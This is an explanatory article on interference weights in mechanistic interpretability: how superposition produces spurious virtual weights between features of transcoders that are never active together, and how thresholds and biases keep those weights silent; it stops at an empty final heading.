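# Interference weights between features that are never active together

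## Features, virtual weights and the global weight graph

Interference weights are connections between components of a neural network that either don't affect its performance or slightly worsen it. They arise because the network represents more concepts than its internal vectors have dimensions. They are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers in this field want a single diagram of a language model's connections that holds for any text. When they compute one, many of the strongest connections join components that are never active at the same time, and most of these connections seem to play no part in processing real text.

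A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Both kinds of layer read the vector and add their output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing and everything one layer passes to another goes through it. They calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have as many again, so the neurons have to share those dimensions.

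### Features, superposition and transcoders

A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, so single neurons make poor units for a wiring diagram. Researchers instead use features, which are the units of a sparse dictionary learned from the model's activations. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, is active on few tokens, and often matches a concept a person can name, such as Polish surnames.

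If feature directions had to be orthogonal, a stream of 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that exceed this limit by storing features in nearly orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. One active feature then makes others look slightly active too. When features are sparse, though, they are seldom active together, and the network gains more from representing extra features than it loses to this interference.

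The dictionaries that matter most for wiring diagrams are transcoders. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that researchers train to reproduce what an MLP layer outputs from what it takes in. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP and $z$ lists the activations of the features. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, the direction it reads from the residual stream. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it writes. Training penalises a poor copy of the MLP's output and also penalises feature activity, which keeps most features silent on any one token. In a blind check of 50 random features from a transcoder for a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and his co-authors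 found an interpretable pattern in 41.

A feature's pre-activation is its total input, including the bias. ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many transcoders use other activation functions, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) lists JumpReLU and Top-k as common choices. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature. It sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5, for example, a pre-activation of 1.4 becomes 0 and one of 2.0 stays 2.0.

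An ordinary transcoder replaces the MLP of one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on 18L, an 18-layer Anthropic research model, and up to 30 million on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the MLPs of 18L with the largest CLT, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts. This match is good enough to study but far from exact. A connection between two CLT features is therefore primarily a fact about the CLT, and a further check is needed to show that the original model works the same way.

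### The virtual weight

Because layers only add to the residual stream, anyone can multiply out what one component writes and what a later component reads, and get a direct connection between the two, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues introduced these products in 2021 under the name virtual weights, for whole layers. Between two CLT features, a source $s$ and a target $t$ in a later layer, the virtual weight is a single number:

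$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle .$$

The sum runs from the source's layer through the layer just before the target's. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

Take a residual stream with three dimensions, a source in layer 1 and a target in layer 3. The source writes $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0)$ at layer 1 and $(0.2,\ 0.3,\ -0.1)$ at layer 2. Whatever it writes at layer 3 comes too late, since the target has already read the stream. The two decoder vectors add up to $(0.8,\ 0.5,\ -0.1)$. If the target's encoder vector is $(0.5,\ 0.4,\ 1.0)$, then

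$$V_{st} = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.5 .$$

Suppose the source responds to the word "chess" and the target prepares the model to name a game. A weight of 0.5 between them then seems sensible. A third feature $u$, also in layer 3, responds to Portuguese legal prose and has the encoder vector $(0.9,\ -0.2,\ 0.2)$. Its weight from the source is $0.72 - 0.10 - 0.02 = 0.6$, which is larger than the target's even though a connection from "chess" to Portuguese legal prose makes no sense. This can happen because the formula uses only the two features' directions, not when they are active, so it gives a number for every pair.

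Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore treats virtual weights in these models as correct only up to that factor. At any one token, the factor is the same for everything a given target reads, so it scales all of the target's inputs equally and doesn't change their order.

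### A graph for one prompt and a graph for all of them

On a given prompt, the source feature adds its activation times the virtual weight to the target's pre-activation. If the chess feature has activation 4, it adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to the game-naming feature's pre-activation at that token. If it is inactive, it adds nothing. Dunefsky and his co-authors stress that this contribution factors into an activation that changes with the input and an inner product that stays fixed once training ends.

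Ameisen and colleagues use such products to build attribution graphs, each describing one prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and terms for what the CLT fails to reconstruct. Each edge is the amount one node contributes to another. The graph omits features that are inactive on the prompt, along with their virtual weights, however large.

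The global weight graph has no such filter, so it connects every feature to every feature in a later layer. The largest 18L dictionary, with its 10 million features spread evenly over 17 layers, has about 47 trillion such pairs. On average, 88 features are active on a token. They form fewer than 4,000 pairs, and direct connections have an effect at that token only within those pairs.

The global weight graph is still useful because it can show connections that hold across inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. We can answer such questions from the fixed weights. In arithmetic, for example, Ameisen's team found that features for producing a number ending in 5 receive input from features for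 "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", a general rule that no single sum would reveal.

The virtual weight covers only the direct path through the residual stream at a single token position. A source feature can also affect a target through an attention layer, which carries the source's output to another position, or through intermediate features. The edges of an attribution graph include the attention path, but the plain global graph leaves it out. Two features can therefore still be connected when the virtual weight between them is weak or missing.

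### The "Say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with one feature from 18L, which they had labelled "Say a game name". They usually use labels of this form for features that make the model more likely to output a certain kind of word. They plotted the feature's largest positive and negative virtual weights by magnitude. Two of the features it was connected to made obvious sense, another "Say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee. Many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

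Ameisen's team re-ranked the connections in the plot with TWERA, a score that multiplies each virtual weight by statistics of how the two features are active together. Many more of the top connections then made sense, so the team rejected the explanations that the CLT had learned poor features or that virtual weights carry no usable information. The two connections that already made sense remained among the top connections. This evidence covers only one feature, relatedness was judged by eye, and a score that rewards joint activity will favour related features to some degree whatever the weights are. Still, it suggests that the raw list mixes real connections with spurious ones. The team calls the spurious part interference. Because millions of features share one residual stream, features that never activate together on ordinary text can still have large weights between them.

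Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the main motive for studying attribution graphs, which analyse a model prompt by prompt, was to avoid interference weights. They suspect that these weights may be the fundamental obstacle to analysing a model globally.

### Unused, ineffective and harmful

A researcher who meets an odd connection in the global graph can ask several different things about it, and the answers need separate names.

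- An unused weight joins two features that are never co-active, meaning active on the same token, anywhere in the data sampled. A record of which features fire on which tokens is enough to find it.
- An ineffective weight makes no appreciable difference to the model's output probabilities. To establish this, someone has to measure or estimate what happens to the output without the weight.
- A harmful weight raises the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. Take the weight away and the model predicts a little better.

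A positive weight that is unused on a dataset is also ineffective on it, so it cannot be harmful there. Whenever the source is active, the target stays below its threshold even with the weight's positive contribution, so removing the weight changes nothing. This reasoning does not apply to a negative weight, because the weight itself may be keeping the target inactive.

A weight can also do harm while in constant use. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and looked at the direct connections from each input token to each possible next token. The largest weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Since the model scores its whole vocabulary at every position, this weight shifts some probability towards a wrong continuation every time "IN" appears. The shift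 is tiny because other paths through the model push "utions" down. The connections from "IN" with the strongest effects change the output roughly a thousand times as much. The weight is therefore used and harmful, but close to ineffective. Whether it counts as ineffective depends on where one draws the line, since Turner and colleagues found that the effects of the weights from "IN" form a continuum, with no gap separating the weights that matter from the rest.

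### Two definitions of interference

None of the three labels means exactly the same thing as "interference". Olah, Turner and Conerly give two definitions of interference and apply them to a toy network small enough that the correct answer is known. The network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then outputs a reconstruction of them. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to every other feature with a weight of 0.

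The first definition compares the weight in the trained network with the weight it ideally ought to have:

$$\text{observed weight} = \text{ideal weight} + \text{interference}.$$

If two unrelated features have a weight of 0.3 between them, all of it is interference. If a feature connects to itself with a weight of 0.8, the interference is $-0.2$. Interference in this sense is a quantity, so a useful connection can contain some.

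The second definition looks at the loss. Remove one weight, leave everything else in place, and record the change:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{without the weight}} - L_{\text{with the weight}}.$$

A weight is real if its $\Delta L$ is clearly positive, and any other weight counts as interference. In one test, Olah and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0001. The self-connection of 0.8 now counts as real, since the network does worse without it. Turner, Wu and Batson adopt this definition, under which interference weights are those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

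The definition based on ideal weights is hard to apply because nobody has a list of them for a real language model. One could in principle expand the model so that every virtual weight became a free parameter, train it further and see which weights shrink, but Olah's team warn that the expanded model might also learn connections that the original did not represent. The loss-based definition needs only the model and some data, but it tests weights one at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) argues that this misses interactions between weights that are removed together. Both definitions also require too much computation to apply across a large model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

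Co-activation is much easier to check, which makes it an appealing stand-in, but it is only evidence for interference and does not define it. The "utions" weight is interference even though both features it connects are active, and an unused negative weight may be necessary. Even an unused positive weight, which did nothing on the sampled text, might matter for rare text that the sample missed. Ameisen and colleagues gathered co-activation statistics over about 150 million tokens and still called the unused weights they found suggestive of interference, "not conclusive proof".

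## Why unrelated features end up with large weights between them

Some overlap between feature directions is unavoidable, and among millions of overlaps a few will be large by chance. Training does little to remove an overlap between two features that never fire together. The width of the residual stream and the size of the dictionary are enough to estimate how large the chance weights will be.

### The minimum amount of overlap

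Suppose that $n$ features in one layer each have a counterpart in a later layer. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its counterpart and 0 to everything else, so the weights would form the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But the layers are connected through a stream of $d$ dimensions, so the actual weights form a matrix $M$ that is the product of a matrix of $n$ encoder vectors and a matrix of $n$ decoder vectors, each vector with $d$ entries. This product has rank at most $d$. If $d$ is smaller than $n$, $M$ can't equal the identity, and keeping the weights of 1 forces some of the zeros to become nonzero.

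A short argument shows by how much. Let $M$ have ones on its diagonal, so that its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is $n$. A matrix of rank $d$ has at most $d$ nonzero singular values, and these must add up to at least the trace. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when the total of $n$ is spread evenly over all $d$ of them, and that sum is $d \times (n/d)^2 = n^2/d$. The squared singular values of any matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, so

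$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{d}.$$

The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this total. The other $n(n-1)$ entries share the rest, which gives them a root mean square of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}\,.$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared weights add up to at least 500, of which the diagonal accounts for only 100. The other 9,900 weights ought to be zero, but their squares add up to at least 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least about 0.20.

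*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument for feature directions of unit length. In that case, the same expression is also a lower limit, called the Welch bound, on the largest single overlap. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the limit approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.22 for 20 dimensions. It therefore depends almost entirely on the width of the stream, and going from 100 features to a million barely changes it.

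A network can reduce the total squared error by making its real weights smaller than 1, but this doesn't make the graph easier to read. Shi and colleagues compare readouts for uncorrelated features that all vary equally, with directions spread as evenly as possible. In the example with 100 features, the best linear readout shrinks every weight by a factor of five, which reduces the total squared error from 400 to 80. The real weights become 0.2 and the typical interference weight becomes 0.04, so interference is still a fifth the size of a real connection.

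In the best arrangements, the inner products between all pairs of directions are of the same size. For example, three unit vectors at 120 degrees in a plane have pairwise inner products of $-0.5$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proved that when such an arrangement has $n > d + 1$ directions in $d$ dimensions, at most one direction has mostly positive or mostly negative inner products with the others. Even an ideal packing of that size therefore contains many positive weights between unrelated features.

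Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that $n$ features in $d$ dimensions can all overlap equally only when $n$ is at most $d(d+1)/2$. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 8.4 million features. A dictionary of 10 million must therefore have uneven overlaps, some larger than the average.

### The largest of 10 million chance weights

Random directions give a convenient estimate of how large the biggest overlaps are. For two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, we can choose $d$ perpendicular axes so that one vector lies along an axis. The other vector's squared components along these axes add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the squared inner product of the two vectors averages $1/d$. The inner product is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or about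 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles among many random directions approach a normal distribution as the number of dimensions grows, so we can use a normal table to estimate the largest overlaps.

When one target feature is compared with 10 million random sources, the largest chance weight will be about $5.2/64$, or 0.08, because a normal variable exceeds 5.2 standard deviations about once in 10 million draws. If the target also has one real connection with a weight of 0.05, that weight is at 3.2 standard deviations, and about 0.07% of the chance weights, or roughly 6,900, are larger. Sorting by magnitude roughly doubles the number of chance weights ahead of the real one, because it also counts large negative weights.

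The result depends strongly on the width of the stream. The table shows the same calculation for other widths, with 10 million sources and a real weight of 0.05.

| Width of the stream | Standard deviation of a chance weight | Largest chance weight | Chance weights above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.16 | 548,000 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.11 | 118,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 6,900 |
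| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.06 | 30 |

A bigger dictionary mostly adds more spurious connections of similar size. With 100 million sources at a width of 4,096, the largest chance weight rises only from 0.081 to 0.088, but ten times as many chance weights exceed 0.05.

Cai and colleagues also derived the distribution of the largest overlap among all pairs of directions. For 10 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.12. They point out that the same quantity measures how strong a spurious correlation can get when many variables are compared over few observations. The number of dimensions corresponds to the number of observations, so among 10 million unrelated variables compared over 4,096 observations, some will appear correlated.

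In a real dictionary, these figures depend on the lengths of the vectors. The standard deviation becomes $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the product of the lengths of the source's summed decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. A source with an unusually long decoder vector will have large weights to everything.

These figures are illustrative, since learned directions are not random. Related features often cluster, which leaves parts of the space crowded. If the directions mostly occupied 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions, the row for 1,024 would be the better guide. But training can also limit the largest overlaps.

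Measurements suggest that the estimate is roughly right. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models and found that the average squared overlap between output vectors, one for each token, falls roughly as $1/d$. These vectors come from the models themselves rather than a transcoder, but there are likewise more of them than dimensions. In the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the weights from the token "IN" to the 4,096 possible next tokens look approximately normally distributed. Their median magnitude is about a third of the largest. For that many draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, it would be closer to a fifth, so the largest weights may be somewhat smaller than chance alone would produce. Olah and colleagues similarly found that the interference weights in a fully trained toy network, whose features were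 each active on one input in a thousand, had no clean geometric pattern but seemed to stay below a ceiling.

### Pairs that training leaves free to overlap

The calculation so far treats all unrelated pairs alike, but training doesn't, because an overlap increases the loss more when the two features are often active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single dimension. One feature writes $+1$ to it and the other writes $-1$. One ReLU outputs the positive part of the result and another outputs the negative part.

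The network recovers a feature perfectly when only that feature is active, but when both are active they cancel and the network misses both. If each feature is independently active with probability $p$, the total error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores one feature and leaves out the other. For features that are active 2% of the time, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0008, and leaving one out gives 0.02. If the two are never active together, sharing causes no error, but the weight between them is still $-1$, as large as a real connection.

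A positive overlap is more likely to cause errors than a negative one, because the active source pushes up a target that should stay silent. This causes an error even when only the source is supposed to be on, unless the target's bias or threshold cancels the push. We should therefore expect the largest weights between features that never co-occur to be negative, and in toy networks they are.

Olah and colleagues tested this with two sets of 100 features. On each input, they chose one set and activated two random features from it, each at a strength between 0 and 1, so features from different sets were never active together. After training, the weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. Any given pair from the same set was active together on only about one input in 9,900, but this was enough to make a visible difference. Elhage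 and colleagues had reported the same tendency in toy networks in 2022. Features that tend not to occur together were more likely to interfere with each other, especially negatively. The networks placed features that do occur together at right angles where there was room, and close to each other otherwise.

Many features of language rarely occur together. For example, a passage in Arabic is rarely also in Korean or Russian. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They suggested that languages are natural to put in superposition because they are essentially mutually exclusive. In the one-layer model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, one feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, particularly French,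 but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. These weights turned out to be ineffective or harmful, so a researcher who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that French word endings predict Arabic.

### Weight superposition

When features share dimensions, the connections between them have to share parameters too. The name for this, weight superposition, comes from a short note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The note describes what happens to the weights a network would ideally have between two layers when both layers hold their features in superposition.

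Let the unit vectors $a_i$ be the directions of the features in the earlier layer and $b_j$ those in the later one, and let $W^*_{ij}$ be the ideal weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The network packs all of these into one smaller matrix:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\; b_j\, a_i^{\top}.$$

To recover the weight from feature $k$ to feature $l$, one multiplies by their directions:

$$b_l^{\top} W a_k = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,\langle a_i, a_k\rangle\,\langle b_j, b_l\rangle .$$

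The term with $i = k$ and $j = l$ is the ideal weight, since both inner products are then 1. The other terms in the sum are interference. How much one connection interferes with another depends on the overlap between their sources multiplied by the overlap between their targets.

Suppose a feature for "chess" has an ideal weight of 1 to a feature that prepares the model to name a game. A feature for tax forms is in the same layer as the game-naming feature, and their directions overlap by 0.2. The chess feature then gets a weight of 0.2 to the tax-form feature. A source feature for volcanoes that overlaps with the chess feature by 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2 to the game-naming feature and only 0.04 to the tax-form feature. Leakage is therefore strongest between connections that share a source or a target, so features with strong real connections should also have the most spurious ones.

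The formula assumes that the smaller matrix is a plain sum of the ideal weights, which Olah and his co-authors had come to doubt by 2025. In their example, the network must multiply each of two features by 2, and the features are stored in opposite directions along one dimension. The formula adds the two contributions to give a weight of 4, but a weight of 2 is enough for both features. They suspect that in some cases the contributions combine more like a maximum than a sum. The 2023 note had already remarked that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere constructively. The formula is a good guide to where interference comes from, but one can't simply invert it to recover the ideal weights.

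### Early signs in a one-layer language model

Most of this thinking comes from patterns that Bricken and colleagues noticed in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features. They then computed each feature's logit weights, which are its virtual weights to the output tokens. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, so these weights show which tokens a feature makes more or less likely.

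A feature for Hebrew text had weights clustered around zero for most tokens. It had large positive weights for a much smaller group, the Hebrew characters and the fragments of characters that the tokenizer produces. This is what one would expect if the feature had a few real connections and thousands of accidental ones.

The groups were less clearly separated for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its weights also had a second group, made up of tokens typical of base64, but there was no gap between that group and the central heap. Part of the reason may have nothing to do with interference. The token "fr" occurs in base64 strings but is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the feature to raise that token's score only slightly. Whatever the cause, a cutoff on size would not separate real connections from accidental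 ones here. Olah and colleagues regard this overlap as a critical part of the difficulty with interference weights, and they built a second toy network specifically to reproduce it.

Bricken's team also trained a second transformer with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In it, they found a close counterpart for each feature they had studied in detail. The activations of the two Hebrew features had a correlation of 0.92, and those of the two base64 features had a correlation of 0.85.

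Bricken and colleagues then plotted each token's logit weight in one model against its weight in the other. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, the Arabic tokens gathered in the top right corner because both models had learned to raise their scores. The weights in the central heap were relatively uncorrelated, so a token with a slightly high weight in one model was not especially likely to have one in the other. They proposed that the heap was "weight interference". The model might do better if all of these weights were zero, but superposition doesn't allow it.

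### Reproducing the pattern where the answer is known

Olah and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their toy network of 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. Only 100 of the network's 10,000 virtual weights should exist, the ones connecting each feature to itself.

The researchers plotted a histogram of all the weights and coloured each one by how much the loss changed when they removed it. The histogram looked much like the Hebrew plot, with a broad heap around zero and a small group of large positive weights to the right. Removing the weights in that small group affected the loss most. The comparison isn't exact, since the toy histogram pools the weights of all features while the Hebrew plot shows those of only one. Some of the resemblance is also by design, because the researchers stopped training early to make the network look more like the language model.

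The comparison between two random seeds also matched the result from the language model. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were independent between the two networks. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

This suggests testing weights by training two models and trusting only the weights they share. The test works when features are uncorrelated, as they were in this toy network. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that correlations between features strongly influence which ones interfere. If so, two models might make the same accidental connections. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured this effect in small networks that represented 6, 30 or 90 classes in a third as many dimensions. For each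 setting, the researchers trained ten networks and compared the overlaps between the same pairs of classes across networks. The average correlation of these overlaps between networks was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and rose to between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations ran through all the inputs.

If two language models agree on a weight, the connection may be real, or correlations in the text may have led both models to the same overlap. If they disagree, the weight is probably interference, provided that the features correspond between the two models.

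### Overlap that helps

Correlated features also complicate the idea that overlap is only noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) split Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each one. They trained a network of the same general kind to compress each chunk's list of words and then reconstruct it. The features are words, and their correlations come from real writing.

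In this network, words that often appear together help reconstruct each other. "December" has a positive overlap with "Christmas", so when both are in a chunk, "December" strengthens the reconstruction of "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, though, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but did much better when related words were also present. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out chunks that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from wrongly outputting it.

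The mathematics is simplest for a network without a ReLU, when the data vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions. Let $f_i$ be the value of feature $i$ and $P_{ii}$ its weight to itself. The other features then contribute exactly

$$(1 - P_{ii})\, f_i .$$

If a feature's weight to itself is 0.3, its correlated neighbours supply the other 0.7 of its value. This arrangement also needs smaller weights than one that relies on a ReLU to filter out interference. Accordingly, Prieto and colleagues saw it most in networks that were very narrow or trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They leave open exactly when each mechanism dominates. Their network only reconstructs its input, but it produced clusters of related words and a circle of months, both of which resemble structures researchers have found in real language models.

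The two definitions of interference classify the weight from "December" to "Christmas" differently. A perfect reconstruction would connect each word only to itself, so by that standard the whole weight is interference. By the loss-based definition, it is a real connection, because the network does worse without it. It is also easy to tell apart from the unused weights in a global graph by checking whether the two features are ever active together, since overlap can help in this way only when both are active.

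## How thresholds and biases keep these weights from acting

A large positive weight between unrelated features can stay silent for two reasons. Its source may be inactive, so that it contributes nothing. Or the source may be active while the target's total input stays below the target's threshold, in which case the target outputs zero anyway. Both follow from the way a target feature $t$ computes its activation:

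$$h_t = b_t + r_t + \sum_s a_s V_{st}, \qquad a_t = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{if } h_t > \theta_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$, $V_{st}$ is its virtual weight to the target, and $b_t$ is the target's bias. The term $r_t$ covers everything else the target reads from the residual stream, such as token embeddings and the outputs of attention layers. The target's learned threshold is $\theta_t$, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as positive.

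When an interference weight has no effect, it is usually because its source feature is inactive. In the largest 18L dictionary, 88 of 10 million features are active on a token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 114,000, and its outgoing weights have no effect on the rest.

When the source is active, it helps to move the bias to the other side. The target fires when

$$r_t + \sum_s a_s V_{st} \;>\; \theta_t - b_t ,$$

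and the right-hand side is the target's effective threshold. In the earlier example, the "chess" feature had a weight of 0.6 to a feature for Portuguese legal prose. With an activation of 4, it adds 2.4 to that feature's input. If the effective threshold is 3 and the other inputs add up to 0.2, the total of 2.6 is too small and the legal-prose feature outputs zero.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes large weights that fail to switch a feature on. The feature fires on newlines in blocks of code declarations, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Every token has a position, so one of these sources is always active. But position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. In the sampled contexts, the sum of the two reached at most about 30% of the effective threshold. Someone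 who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that position decides when this feature fires.

### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

A dictionary can also filter interference with a plain ReLU and a negative bias. A bias of $-0.6$ blocks any input up to 0.6, but it also subtracts 0.6 from every input that gets through. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this problem to using one number both to determine whether the feature fires and to set the zero point for measuring how strongly it fires. Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't help much, because the correction is right for only one input value. JumpReLU uses a separate number for each purpose. The table compares ReLU and JumpReLU for a feature with an effective threshold of 0.6, where the JumpReLU has no bias.

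| Input | ReLU, bias −0.6 | Same ReLU, output × 2.5 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Ordinary gradient descent gets no signal for learning the threshold, because a slight change to it usually alters nothing when no pre-activation lies between the old and new values. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, uses an approximate gradient that depends only on pre-activations in a narrow band around the threshold. The training loss penalizes both active features and reconstruction errors, so the threshold should rise if the inputs in that band are mostly noise and fall if they are mostly useful. An interference weight that leaves its target far below the threshold does not affect where the threshold settles.

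TopK keeps the $k$ features with the largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so its cutoff varies by token rather than being a stored threshold. Suppose $k$ is 3 and interference gives a feature a pre-activation of 0.5. If the other candidates are at 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the feature is set to zero. If they are at 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the same 0.5 is the third largest and the feature fires. When only two features are really present on a token, the third place goes to whichever other feature has the most interference, provided its pre-activation is positive.

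The two kinds of cutoff, TopK and a fixed threshold, are partly interchangeable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced TopK with a fixed threshold at test time in autoencoders trained with TopK. The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs as well as with TopK when the threshold left fewer features active than in training, but worse when it left more active.

Noise affects JumpReLU and TopK differently. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders under added noise, with a target of 256 active features. At the two noisiest settings, the JumpReLU version had only 203 and 122 active features, because noise pushed pre-activations below the threshold faster than training could lower it. At another setting, it had 30% more than the target. TopK always keeps the same number of features active, so noise can change only which ones are active.

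### The sum of 88 small pushes

A target receives interference from all of its active sources at once. Suppose 88 sources are active, each with activation 1, and each has a chance weight to the target with a standard deviation of 1/64, the figure for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Some of the contributions are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The variances of independent contributions add up, which gives the sum a standard deviation of

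$$\frac{\sqrt{88}}{64} \approx 0.147 .$$

Suppose also that a target that should be active gets an input of 1 from its real sources, and a target that should be silent gets only interference. The table shows what different thresholds would do in a dictionary with 10 million targets and no biases.

| Threshold | False activations per token | Real activations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.03% |
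| 0.6 | 210 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the false activations by a factor of nearly 900, but it also keeps about one real feature in eleven from activating. At 0.6, the false activations would outnumber the 88 real ones. The 18L dictionary can't have that many false activations, because its average of 88 active features already includes any false ones. Even if all 88 were false, the typical threshold would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, or 0.63 in this example.

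None of these false activations comes from one large weight. Across 10 million targets, the largest chance weight from any one source is about 0.08, and that source would need an activation above 7 to push its target past 0.6 on its own. But a target crosses 0.6 when its 88 inputs average 0.007 each, which is less than half the standard deviation of a single chance weight. All 88 weights could therefore sit in the middle of the weight histogram, where they wouldn't stand out.

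The largest weight makes a false activation more likely. If a target has a threshold of 0.6 and a weight of 0.08 from one active source, the other 87 have to supply only 0.52. The chance that the target fires falsely then rises from about 1 in 47,000 to about 1 in 5,600. Even so, deleting the target's strongest connection would leave most of the interference in place, so a list of its strongest connections is a poor guide to the interference it receives.

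The results depend heavily on the assumptions, because a small change in the spread of the noise has a large effect on its extremes.

- A target in a middle layer can only receive input from earlier layers. With 44 active sources instead of 88, a threshold of 0.6 would let through about 0.04 false activations per token instead of 210.
- If one of the 88 sources has an activation of 10, it contributes more variance than all the others combined. The standard deviation rises to 0.21, and a threshold of 0.8 now lets through about 900 false activations.
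- Features that are active together are often related, so their decoder vectors may point in slightly similar directions. If the average cosine between them is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 0.20, and a threshold of 0.8 lets through about 330.

The last case matters most for real text, where features are rarely independent. Prieto and colleagues found that correlated features can also help reconstruct each other, so a threshold set to remove all interference would remove some useful input too.

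### How much noise a nonlinearity can remove

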